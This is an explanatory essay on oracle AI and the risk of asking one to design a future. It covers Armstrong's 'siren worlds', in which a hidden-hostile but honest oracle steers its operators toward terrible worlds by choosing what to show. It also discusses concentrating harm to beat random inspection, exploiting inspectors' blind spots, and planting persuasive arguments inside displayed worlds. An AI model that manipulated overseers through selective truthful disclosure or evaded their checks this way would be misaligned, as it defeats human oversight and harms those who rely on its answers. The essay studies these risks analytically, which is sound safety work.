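# Oracle AI and the danger of asking it to design utopias

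## What an oracle AI is and why people wanted one

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can influence the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery and spends no money, and the people who read its answers decide what to do about them. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm, have argued about the idea since the 2000s. People wanted an oracle because it might let them use a mind much better than their own without giving it any power. How much protection this restriction gives is not entirely clear, but it depends a good deal on what people ask.

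Wilks (2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains of thought. The definition requires many domains because a calculator already outperforms everyone at arithmetic. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do.

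Optimisation means searching through possibilities for ones that score well by some standard. Utility is that score, a number that is higher for outcomes the system's goals favour. An unfriendly AI is one whose aims conflict with human welfare. It need not be malicious, because badly specified goals can cause the same conflict. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is rewarded whenever people smile, on the theory that happy people smile. It might cut off their faces and wire them into permanent grins, which would count as success by the standard its makers chose.

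### Four kinds of machine and one request

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AIs into four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the scheme in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group.

An oracle AI only answers questions. If someone asks it how to cure malaria, it returns text describing a molecule, how to make it, and perhaps its side effects. Chemists then decide whether to make the drug.

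A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. If told to cure malaria, it would order the reagents, run the trials and ship the drug.

A sovereign AI acts on its own to pursue objectives that may extend far into the future. One with the standing objective of improving human health might work on malaria without anyone mentioning the disease, and would then move on to the next problem without asking.

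A tool is software that its makers did not design to pursue goals. For example, a chemist loads a protein from the malaria parasite into a program, which ranks a few million compounds by how tightly they should bind to the protein.

Bostrom grants that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine, and that each caste could more or less emulate the others. An oracle that can describe a cure, for example, can presumably also describe how to build a genie. The castes therefore do not differ much in what they could ultimately bring about, so other differences are more useful for distinguishing them. Grace suggests two scales: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how far humans have an ongoing say in what it does. Oracles leave humans a large say, but they can differ in how far they act on preferences, because Bostrom's category includes both a goalless tool and a rational agent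 that can act only by answering. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on advanced AI, instead classifies oracles as a subtype of genies.

Where Bostrom compares oracles with genies, he favors oracles. He points out that anyone planning to keep a genie under heavy physical containment might do better to give it less access to the world from the start and ask it for blueprints instead.

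### Why answers looked safer than actions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the fullest early treatment of oracles, starts from the claim that there is no strong reason to think human intelligence is the upper limit for machines. A system far more intelligent than humans would have great power to direct the future, and it would use that power to pursue whatever goals it had, flaws included. The natural remedy is to get the goals right, but by 2012 that had proved considerably harder than people expected. An oracle design instead limits what the system can do to pursue its goals, whatever they are.

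*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) says that an oracle is appealing because it can influence the world only through its user. If the recipe for the malaria drug looks wrong, the chemist can throw it away, whereas a genie could ship the drug before anyone checked it. The paper adds that researchers could ask the oracle for help with the hard technical and conceptual problems of designing AIs that act on their own. On this view, people would use the oracle carefully until they knew how to build something better.

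Bostrom adds that an oracle might be useful even if its goals do not match those of its users. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are hard to find but easy to check. The oracle's motives matter little for these, because users can verify the answers themselves.

Questions with checkable answers are often not the ones people most want to ask. Arbital gives the extreme case of an oracle that only reports whether a proposed theorem has a proof in standard set theory. People might manage to build this oracle safely, but nobody knows how to use it to save the world. An oracle that answers a wider range of questions is more valuable, but its answers are harder to check.

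Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an AI with this limit might be safer than an unrestricted one but is still potentially dangerous. Part of the danger comes from the users. Bostrom notes in his book that people can misuse an oracle that works exactly as its builders intended, for example by asking it how to seize power and getting an answer that works. A machine that does only what its users say is as safe as its users, and it may have only one user. This is one reason Bostrom declines to give a simple safety ranking of the castes.

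The rest of the danger comes from the machine. The essay *Tools versus agents* argues that a tool AI is only slightly safer than an AI acting freely, and that an oracle is the more sensible project for anyone not attempting a fully friendly AI. It warns that a superintelligent system may need goals at some point in its development. If the builders fail to remove them all, the finished tool could still pursue those that remain by having humans carry out its plans. An oracle seems open to the same risk, since its users also act on its answers.

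### Does an oracle have goals?

Yudkowsky had attacked the idea four years before the Oxford paper. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he complains that people keep reinventing the oracle, usually starting from the thought that a machine that only answers questions needs no goals, so nobody has to worry about giving it good ones.

Yudkowsky replies that answering a question involves search, because any question has vastly more possible responses than right ones. A response of just 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, can take more forms than a 1 followed by 143 zeros, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Random output would almost never describe a malaria drug correctly. A system that reliably does so must have something in it that favours right answers over wrong ones, and that is already optimisation. The work before the answer takes optimisation too. The system has to plan what to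 learn and reduce its raw data to a usable form, and Yudkowsky also assumes that it has to improve its own code until it is intelligent enough to be worth asking. He measures an optimiser's strength by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities, and by that measure a superintelligent oracle is very strong.

According to Yudkowsky, people think an oracle could answer questions without wanting anything because they imagine themselves in its place. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", it doesn't feel as if you wanted anything. But you had to want to answer. You also needed a watch, the money you once spent on it, and a brain that evolution and childhood had shaped to turn your head and read a dial. You don't notice any of this, so answering questions can seem to need no purpose.

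A goal of answering questions leads to subgoals, such as getting more information and finding more efficient methods. The goal can also go wrong the way the smiles did. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions that are quick and easy to answer.

The claim about search is hard to dispute, but it does not by itself show that an oracle is dangerous. A route planner compares thousands of routes and displays the shortest, and nobody expects it to change the roads to make the next route shorter. It selects its output only for accuracy. The danger arises when a system can also work out that more data or computing power would improve its answers, and has some means of getting them. Yudkowsky more or less assumes this, because he has in mind a machine that rewrites itself. Someone who pictures a fixed program that runs one search and halts can reasonably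 be less worried. The argument does establish that an oracle is not free of goals by default, so anyone who calls it safe because it only answers questions still has to show what it is optimising for. Yudkowsky does not say that an oracle is impossible to build. He says that getting one to answer only the programmers' questions, in the way the programmers meant them, is a large part of the problem that the oracle was supposed to avoid.

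*Dreams of Friendliness* also raises the problem of what happens when people act on an oracle's answers. A friendly AI acting in the world would manage the consequences of its own actions and avoid plans that destroyed something people value. An oracle only gives people an answer. It would have to share their values, or at least know them thoroughly and have some reason to speak up, to consider what will happen when they act on the answer and warn them if they were about to lose something of value. Yudkowsky gives the example of asking an oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. He argues that the oracle would need to solve the whole problem of friendly AI to answer correctly, so using an oracle saves no work on questions of this kind.

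### How far present systems fit

Chat models are the nearest thing to an oracle in everyday use, since a person types a question and the model returns text. Many of the same models now also run as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line and take many steps between human instructions. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that did the work of a genie rather than an oracle. Some translated a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and others found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligent oracle with no goals of its own is possible in theory, but they expect economic pressure to reduce human oversight to favour autonomous systems. They also doubt that the line between oracle and agent is sharp, since a question-answering model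 that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) make much the same concession, although they propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as the safer path. They add that even an honest prediction can change what it predicts, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as better than humans in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level, let alone superintelligent.

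### Utopia, eutopia and the request

A utopia is an imagined ideal society. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 from the Greek for "no place", with a pun on *eutopia*, "good place". Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, points out that some people's utopia would be far from ideal for others. He guesses that a truly utopian future is unlikely even if human values of some sort stay in control.

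A eutopia is a future that is good, even if it doesn't sound good to people when they hear it described. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use the word more strictly, for a future close to the best one possible, and argue that reaching it will be very hard. Forethought, the research group that published their paper, compares the task to sailing for an uninhabited island, where the odds of success depend on how large and visible the island is and how well the ship can navigate.

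If an oracle can find a cure for malaria among millions of molecules, people will sooner or later think of asking it to design a good future and tell them how to reach it. They would hope for a description of a world and an implementation pathway, meaning the steps that would bring that world about. The operators, who question the oracle and decide whether to act on its answers, would review the description and, if they approved of it, start on the steps. Armstrong built a thought experiment around this request in 2014, with an oracle that has to answer honestly.

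## How an honest oracle can steer by choosing what to show

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong imagines a superintelligent oracle that wants terrible things to happen, which makes it worse than one that is badly programmed or indifferent to people. It has hidden this from its builders, because nearly any AI would benefit from not looking evil. But the builders have confined it to answering questions, and its programming forces it to be honest.

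The operators ask this oracle for future worlds and build the ones they approve. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that each plan for building a world works perfectly, so the operators get exactly the world they inspected. The oracle cannot lie about the design or build anything the operators turned down, so it can only choose which worlds to present.

Armstrong thinks this is enough for the oracle to get what it wants. His argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

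1. The oracle wants outcomes that its operators would hate, and they do not know this.
2. Everything the oracle tells them is true, and its implementation pathways work.
3. The oracle chooses which worlds they see.
4. Some of the worlds that would pass inspection are terrible.
5. The oracle can find one of those worlds.
6. The operators build what they approve.

Conclusion: the operators build a terrible world, and the oracle never tells them anything false.

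Premise 2, that the oracle is honest, is a concession to people who favour oracles, since an oracle that could lie would be more dangerous. The argument for premise 4, that terrible worlds can pass inspection, is that a future universe is vast and the criteria for judging it (the operators' values, questions and checks) are much simpler. Armstrong calls a world that looks irresistible but hides great harm a siren world.

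### A menu of a thousand worlds

Suppose that 1,000 worlds would pass the operators' inspection, and that 10 of them are terrible in ways the operators can't detect. Operators who chose one of the 1,000 at random would get a terrible world 1% of the time, but a hostile oracle choosing for them would pick a terrible one every time, without telling them anything false.

Asking for more options gives the operators only limited protection. If they ask for five worlds and choose their favourite, the oracle can show them five terrible ones. If they ask for 20, it has to include at least 10 harmless ones, and operators who cannot tell the difference will choose a terrible one half the time. With 100 options, the chance falls to 10%, and they would have to see all 1,000 to get back to 1%. These figures understate the risk, because the oracle also chooses which harmless worlds to include and can pick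 the dullest.

If only one passing world in a billion were terrible, a random draw would be very safe, but a hostile oracle would need to find only that one. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point by adapting an old puzzle in which a machine's owner offers you money to press a button, and each press has a one in five million chance of killing you. In the commenter's version, each press produces a new future world, with a small chance of a siren world that you will be unable to refuse. If the worlds come up at random, it may be sensible to press the button a limited number of times. But if the AI can influence which worlds come up, the commenter concluded, you should never press it, because a siren world would almost inevitably appear on the first try.

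Armstrong recommends satisficing (taking an option that is good enough instead of the one that scores highest) for searches that have no hostile designer. Another commenter asked why an evil oracle would not defeat this too. Armstrong agreed that it would, and said the operators would probably be in more trouble than if they had asked for the best world. He doesn't say why, but one reason is that a lower bar gives the oracle more terrible worlds to choose from. Suppose it lets through 100,000 worlds, of which 500 are terrible. A random draw is now safer, with a 0.5% chance of a terrible world, but the oracle can pick the worst of 500 instead of the worst of 10.

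### A prosecutor who tells the truth

The operators in the menu example don't know that the oracle is steering them, but a model from economics suggests that it could steer them even if they did. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who only wants to reach the right verdict. Both start out believing that the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he designed it to get convictions.

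Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100, because each is more likely innocent than guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an imperfect investigation. He designs it so that every guilty defendant gets a result of "guilty", and so do three in seven of the innocent ones. Three-sevenths of 70 is 30, so 60 defendants get a "guilty" result, and half of them are guilty. An even chance of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. The other 40 get a result of "innocent" and go free.

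He cannot get more than 60 convictions. At least half of the people the judge convicts have to be guilty, or she would stop convicting, and only 30 defendants are guilty. More generally, if the prior probability of guilt is *p* and the judge convicts at a higher threshold *t*, the largest share of defendants he can get convicted is *p*/*t*, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. The evidence doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everyone without looking at it, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. When she uses it, she correctly acquits 40 defendants but is right in only 30 of her 60 convictions, so her total is still 70. Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation, without having told her anything false.

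A stricter judge limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If she demanded 90% certainty, the prosecutor could still get about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, three more than perfect evidence would give him. Robertson studied judges who weigh a wrongful conviction more heavily than a wrongful acquittal, and found that the prosecutor benefits even when this aversion is extreme, as long as he does not underestimate it. If he designs the investigation for a judge who convicts at 50% certainty but she requires 60%, the "guilty" result won't persuade her and he gets no convictions.

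The prosecutor therefore has to know his audience. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The share who are guilty could be as low as 20%, if the judge was only 50% sure of guilt in every conviction and everyone she acquitted was innocent. It could also be close to 70%, if everyone she convicted was guilty and she was nearly 50% sure that each person she acquitted was guilty. A hostile oracle would have similar trouble with operators it knew little about, though a superintelligence would presumably learn about them quickly.

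The parallel with the oracle is not exact. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants, whereas the operators do not know what the oracle wants. More importantly, the prosecutor cannot choose the defendants. However he designs the investigation, the judge's belief in guilt still has to average 30% across all defendants (60% of the time it is 50%, and 40% of the time it is zero). The oracle, however, chooses which world to show the operators. They may be right that only 1% of passing worlds are terrible, but the oracle can still show them a terrible one every time.

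In another respect the prosecutor has an advantage over the oracle, because he commits to the design of his investigation before he knows the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he could not gain more by communicating with the judge in any other way. An oracle that could not commit like this might gain less from operators who fully understood its motives.

In the LessWrong post *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist new to AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend) also connected the model with persuasive AI. One commenter expected that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A court needs only two states, guilty and innocent. Future worlds could also be divided into two, terrible and not terrible, but somebody would have to define "terrible".

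### Can sceptical operators force everything into the open?

An older result in economics is more encouraging. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a separate paper the same year, studied people who must tell the truth but may withhold some of it. If a seller knows the quality of his goods and can prove it, sceptical buyers can force him to reveal it.

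Suppose that used cars come in qualities from 1 to 10, all equally common, and that each seller can either prove the quality of his car or say nothing. If buyers assume that a car without proof is average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will supply proof. The cars without proof now run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 supply it too. The remaining cars average 2, so sellers with a 3 supply proof, and then the average falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 do the same. In the end only sellers with a 1 say nothing, and buyers know that a car without proof is a 1.

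If this worked on an oracle, the premise that terrible worlds can pass inspection would be false. The operators would assume the worst about anything the oracle left out, so they would reject the world if it didn't show them the harm.

This pressure can make the prosecutor reveal everything he has found, but it can't make him investigate further, so he can still limit what the judge learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would get the same 60% even if he could withhold results, provided the judge knew which investigation he had run and could verify whatever he reported. She would treat silence as bad news, just as the car buyers do, so he would gain nothing by staying silent.

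The operators do share one advantage with the car buyers, because a superintelligence that designed a world could hardly claim not to know what was in it. The disclosure result breaks down when a seller might really not know the quality of his goods, since buyers can then no longer assume that his silence means the goods are bad.

In other ways the operators are worse off. They have no particular reason to be sceptical, since the oracle has hidden its aims. They could be sceptical of all oracles as a policy, but nobody can read a complete description of a future universe, so the oracle could disclose everything and still choose what they read first. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* defines manipulation as giving some pieces of disclosed information priority over others in a way that conflicts with the recipients' interests. Its example is a food that contains both whole-grain flour and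 enriched white flour. The seller highlights the whole grain and either doesn't mention the white flour or lists it where it takes more effort to check. The paper argues that such manipulation is effective and harmful even when people are rational and know it is happening.

Operators could respond by rejecting any world that had a part they hadn't examined. They would then reject every world, including good ones, which would keep them safe but make the oracle useless to them.

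Quality also has to be provable. The owner of a used car can prove its mileage with service records, but the operators have no comparable proof that a world is good, because people disagree about what a good world is and more facts about the world do not settle that disagreement.

As a partial remedy, one commenter proposed that the operators could insist on getting the oracle's design for a world in an open-source format. They or other AIs could then check, for example, whether inhabitants who appear to be free really are. This would put the operators in a position more like that of the car buyers. It would probably work best for specific facts that somebody had thought to look for. If other AIs did the checking, the operators would also need some reason to trust them more than they trust the oracle.

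### Arguments inside the world

Seeing a displayed world might influence the operators even if they reject it. A commenter imagined an inspection that shows a predicted image of a random spot on the Earth's surface. The inspector sees a billboard with a very persuasive argument for building a paperclip maximiser (an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips) and instructions for doing so, which the inspector follows. The commenter remarks that this method would be lethal however trivial the decision, even if it were only which shoe to lace first.

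The oracle's honesty doesn't protect the inspectors, because an accurate picture of a billboard can contain false words. The oracle claims only that the billboard would exist in the world it designed, which is true. Inspectors read the billboard's argument before they can reject the world, so the argument can influence them even though the design was supposed to have no effect unless the operators approved it.

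The commenter's version doesn't need a hostile oracle. The operators are deciding whether to buy stock in a small AI startup. If they do, the company builds a paperclip maximiser several years later. That AI works out that it is more likely to exist if the company gets the money, and that influencing the people who inspect predictions of its world would take very little effort, so it has a reason to put up the billboards. A hostile oracle could simply write the billboard into its design. This version has to assume a lot more, because the future AI must act on the chance that somebody once predicted it, and the prediction must be good enough to reproduce its messages.

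Operators could protect themselves by looking only at a few numbers, such as life expectancy or the rate of violent crime, because it is hard for an oracle to persuade them with so little information. But they would also learn much less about the world, and would probably accept a greater number of terrible worlds.

### Objections from the thread

One reader asked how anybody would search through possible futures, since nobody has the computing power to simulate the Earth, let alone a whole universe. The reader didn't see how a terrible world could mislead anyone if it couldn't be simulated. This objection challenges the premise that the oracle can find a terrible world that passes inspection.

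Armstrong partly agreed. He said the problem already existed in the proposal that had inspired him, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity", which defines "good" as the outcome of a hypothetical process. (Christiano replied that his proposal used brute-force search only to find descriptions of physics and of human brains, never to look for good worlds.) Armstrong also pointed out that people might one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its own choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it. This requires no search through universes, but the AI would still decide what to show them.

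His second reply seems right, given how people already plan. City planners don't simulate every resident, and a malicious planner could put a school on contaminated ground without simulating anyone. But the objection does weaken the assumption that the pathway works perfectly, since an oracle that can't compute a whole world can't guarantee how that world will turn out. It could still offer a forecast and choose which plan to present.

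The same reader thought the greater danger was that an unfriendly AI might market itself as friendly and manipulate people into quietly accepting their own extinction, which could take less effort than fighting them. This is close to Armstrong's own case, except that the AI does not need to show any worlds.

A reader also argued to Armstrong that people shouldn't use the oracle to explore possible futures if they can't trust it to answer loosely worded requests. If they can trust it to do that, the reader said, they could have it study a large body of human culture, work out what goodness is and explain it to them.

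If the operators asked the oracle what is good, they could use its explanation to design a world themselves, so the oracle would no longer choose which worlds they see. Armstrong discussed a similar idea with another commenter, who argued that any AI this powerful would understand a word like "liberty" at least as well as ordinary speakers do. Armstrong replied that there is no point in an AI understanding human concepts unless it is motivated to act on them. A hostile oracle might understand goodness perfectly well and have no wish to promote it. It could also choose which explanation to give, because there are many true things to say about goodness and nobody could read them all.

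The commenter argued that people are good at recognising liberty, since anyone who has read Orwell's *1984* and Iain Banks's Culture novels can tell which society has less of it. Another participant, hairyfigment, replied that authors create fictional worlds to be easy for human readers to understand. The commenter then offered North Korea and New Zealand, which nobody created for that purpose. That is a better example, but a hostile oracle would design its worlds to be hard to judge, and nobody designed those countries that way.

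The commenter also suggested simulating the brain of someone who understands liberty and telling the AI to do nothing that the simulated person objects to. Armstrong replied that torture, seduction or a particular way of asking the question can get any answer out of any brain. An AI that had to optimise something subject to the simulated person's approval would phrase the question in whatever way got that approval, even if the AI wasn't malicious.

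The other half of the dilemma, that nobody should consult an oracle they distrust, challenges the premise that the operators build what they approve. It doesn't quite fit the thought experiment, because the operators don't know they have any reason for distrust. Armstrong didn't make this point in reply. He joked that people might consult such an oracle because they hadn't read LessWrong, then called the objection another argument against using constrained but unfriendly AI to do things for us.

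With the mathematical proofs that Bostrom had in mind, a hostile oracle gains nothing by choosing among the answers that pass, because any proof that passes a sound check is valid. But several molecules might cure malaria and pass every trial, and the oracle could pick one that causes cancer 30 years later. The danger depends on how many harmful answers would pass the users' checks, and nobody knows how to estimate that number for whole future worlds.

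## Why approval is a poor measure of a proposed future

The number of harmful worlds that pass inspection depends on how the operators inspect them. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything the operators bring to judging a world. The term covers their values, how they would explore the world and follow up first impressions, the measures and summaries they would use, and any tricks for finding out what is really going on, such as questioning the inhabitants separately and comparing their stories.

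Armstrong says the criteria will be considerably simpler than the universe they are used to judge. This seems unavoidable, because a world of billions of people contains that many minds about as complicated as the inspector's, plus everything else, and the inspector has only one mind, some instruments and limited time to examine it.

As a crude illustration, suppose a world has a million districts and we record only whether anything terrible happens in each. There are 2^1,000,000 such worlds. An inspection that ends in 100 yes-or-no findings can produce only 2^100 different reports, so the average report fits 2^999,900 worlds that the inspectors can't tell apart.

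This doesn't yet show that any of the worlds that pass are terrible. A single yes-or-no finding would be enough if it reliably showed whether a world is good. Armstrong allows that an inspection would work if the criteria were perfect and already included a good solution to the problem of value, but operators who had such a solution would already have solved the problem of building a friendly AI.

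A simple, imperfect check can still be very good at catching accidental errors. A 32-bit checksum, a short number that a program computes from a long file, misses only about one random corruption in four billion. But anyone who knows the formula can make a different file with the same checksum. An inspection of a future world could have the same weakness, and a hostile oracle would search for it.

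If operators add more checks, they give the designer more inspection criteria to satisfy. Armstrong imagines a summary as a first filter, then a deeper automated check, then a brief look by a human to make sure the result isn't absurd. The designer then looks for a world that passes the first two and wins over the human.

The extra filters help somewhat. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 worlds that passed inspection were terrible. A new filter that caught nine of the 10 and rejected no good worlds would cut the risk of drawing a terrible world at random from 1% to about 0.1%, but a hostile oracle would show the operators the one terrible world that the filter missed.

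A check that the designer doesn't know about is more useful, because the designer can't tailor a proposal to pass it. But such a check is hard to keep secret from a superintelligence that studies its operators, and each rejection reveals something about it. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, points out that such leaks come in degrees. At one extreme, developers train an AI directly on the test. At the other, the training data only contains hints about the sort of test they would run, and he thinks they will probably have to accept some of that.

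### Visiting districts at random

Operators could check a proposed world by visiting a random sample of its districts, as auditors sample invoices. Suppose 1,000 of the million districts contain severe harm. One random visit has a 99.9% chance of missing it, so the chance that *n* visits all miss it is about 0.999^*n*. That is 37% for 1,000 visits and 0.7% for 5,000.

So inspectors who see half a percent of this world have a more than 99% chance of finding a harmed district. The size of the world hardly matters. 5,000 visits would work equally well in a world with a billion districts, a million of them harmed.

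How widely the harm is spread matters much more. If the designer moved all the victims into 10 districts, 5,000 visits would miss them 95% of the time, and the inspectors would need about 370,000 visits to be 99% sure of finding one. Armstrong adds that even a small part of a large universe can hold a tremendous amount of suffering.

Persistent inspectors could still find those 10 districts, so the designer would do better to choose a harm they won't recognise. The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits a harmed district can tell that it is harmed. If the inspectors don't count what they see there as harm, they will miss it every time. Making a million visits instead of 1,000 wouldn't help, because extra visits only make it less likely that the inspectors miss the harmed districts by chance.

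Many surgeons had a blind spot of this kind into the 1980s. They operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies did not feel pain as adults do. Drugs that paralysed the muscles kept the babies still. A hospital inspector who shared this belief could have watched every such operation in the country and found nothing wrong. An honest oracle would have had to tell the inspector the truth if asked about pain, but people seldom ask questions they think they can already answer.

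Nobody designed that practice to get past inspectors. Someone trying to get past today's inspectors would look for equivalent beliefs that people hold now, and hardly anyone can list which of these beliefs they hold.

### Checking a proof and judging a society

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of answers that Bostrom would accept even from an oracle with the wrong motives. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program such as Lean can check each step. A mathematician can therefore accept a proof written by an AI without trusting the AI's reasoning or motives, or its developer's word.

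Lean can check that a formal proof establishes a given statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement means what it is supposed to mean. Otherwise, a valid proof of the wrong theorem would pass. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof and doesn't get longer when the proof does, so a few careful readers can check it.

Operators could similarly check parts of a proposed society, such as whether its bridges would stand and whether its budget adds up. To check whether the society is good, they would need a formal definition of "good", and nobody has one. They would therefore have to rely on human judgement for nearly everything that matters about the society, whereas a formal proof requires it for only a few lines.

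The operators therefore fall back on approval, which depends on the judge and the presentation as well as on the proposed world. They may reach a different verdict if they see the same facts about a society in a different order, whereas presentation doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

A commenter on Armstrong's post wanted to call the problem overfitting, the machine-learning term for when a model fits the quirks of its data instead of the underlying pattern. Armstrong thought the two were similar but not the same. An overfitted system has usually fitted random noise, and more data tends to help. A system that aims at approval has fitted the wrong thing, whether people say yes, and more data about their answers would only improve that fit.

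### Honest approval of a bad plan

All this could still be called deception, since the designer hides the harm. But Steiner argued in 2023 that approval would not be good enough even if people could stop AIs from deceiving them. He describes a scenario that many people find tempting as a picture of safe AI. Humans give an AI plenty of feedback, it honestly tells them what its plans would do, and they make the final decision on which plans go ahead. People who find this tempting assume that things will be fine as long as humans stay in control. To get promising plans, the developers in this scenario train the AI on human approval.

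Steiner objects that people are too easy to sway. True statements in the right order can convince them of too many things. Training that rewards convincing plans will produce an AI that makes convincing plans, even if the AI never has a manipulative thought.

The simpler mistake is the one King Midas made when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He didn't think about food, though he did want more gold and nobody had lied to him. People often make less extreme versions of this mistake. They fail to ask about an effect they would have cared about immediately if they had thought of it. They judge a plan by measures that look respectable but leave out much of what matters in life. Or they become invested in a plan and find reasons to discount its problems.

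Steiner points out that an example of a mistake has to describe it in a way that makes it look like one, which makes it tempting to answer each example with "I'd never pick that". The people who make the mistake will have heard a different description, which in his scenario has survived because it appeals to them.

The other mistake can happen when a plan leaves its details for later, for instance by telling the AI to learn more about the world and then use some procedure to decide what to do. People may approve of the procedure without seeing where it leads. Steiner compares an AI that modifies itself to water running downhill, with its goals settling wherever they are most stable. He doesn't want those goals to end up in the equivalent of the Atlantic Ocean, which is fed by so many rivers that its water has lost most of the information about where it came from. Similarly, a procedure that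 leads from very different starting values to the same final set loses most of what was particular to human values.

This seems right for some procedures, but convergence isn't always a bad sign. People who start with different beliefs about the shape of the Earth should end up agreeing, and a philosopher who thinks there are moral facts to discover would hope for similar agreement in ethics. Whether Steiner's ocean is a disaster depends on why the values changed. The AI may have learned something, or the values may have been easy to wear away, and the operators may not be able to tell which.

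Both mistakes raise the awkward question of what makes the plan bad if these people approve of it and nobody deceived them. Steiner admits that his thesis can sound nuts, as if he were claiming private access to some essence of rightness.

His answer is that "human values" refers to several ways of describing people that help make sense of how they act, decide, bargain and reflect on themselves. What people approve of today is only one source of evidence about their values. Others include the preferences their behaviour implies, the brain activity that goes with liking something, what they would conclude after healthy reflection, what their communities value, and what they will approve of later. A search for plans that win approval now can find plans that people approve of but that conflict with the other evidence.

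A slot machine shows on a small scale how people can approve of something that is bad for them. The player agrees to every spin, and nobody has lied about the odds. But the next morning she may regret having played, her family may object, and she may be short of money. These are grounds for saying that something has gone wrong, even if rightness has no essence.

The answer is weaker when the standards conflict. Steiner would combine them using rules that are themselves good by many standards, but he doesn't say what those rules are, so it is unclear how to judge a plan that does well on three standards and badly on two. His answer works best for a plan that has approval and almost nothing else in its favour, which is the case he needs it for. He also concedes that he is attacking a strawman, since no group in AI safety plans to solve deception and then just optimise for approval, but he wrote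 the post because he thinks many people put too much faith in human oversight.

### Better-informed approval

Some cases have a simpler answer. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and box B his volition, meaning what he would want if he knew the facts. Box A is the wrong box by Fred's own standard, so no other standard is needed to judge his choice, and somebody could correct it by simply telling him where the diamond is.

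Operators who knew a lot about a proposed world would still have to predict how it would feel to live there, and people are not good at this even with familiar events. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked junior professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure, a permanent university post. The junior professors expected the decision to make a large difference, but professors who had won or lost tenure in the previous few years reported being about equally happy.

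*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) reports a similar mistake about places. Students in the American Midwest were as satisfied with their lives as students in southern California, yet both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. People think of the weather when they compare the two regions, but mostly think about other things when they live in one of them. Operators inspecting a future world would also compare it with home, and would probably give too much weight to the most striking differences.

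People still know some things about what is good for them. They are right, for example, that they would rather not be in pain. Their mistakes are more about how strongly and for how long a change will affect them.

People predict how much they will enjoy an experience more accurately when they rely on someone who has already had it. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and other colleagues, women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date with a man more accurately when they saw another woman's rating of her date with him than when they saw his profile and photograph. Operators could similarly ask the inhabitants of a proposed world what it is like, but the oracle designed the inhabitants too.

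Full-information theories, which go back to Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, define a person's good as roughly what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Peter Railton's version treats the fully informed person as an adviser and asks what she would want her ordinary self to want. This lets the theory count a map as good for Fred, because a fully informed Fred would want his ordinary self to have one even though he has no use for it himself.

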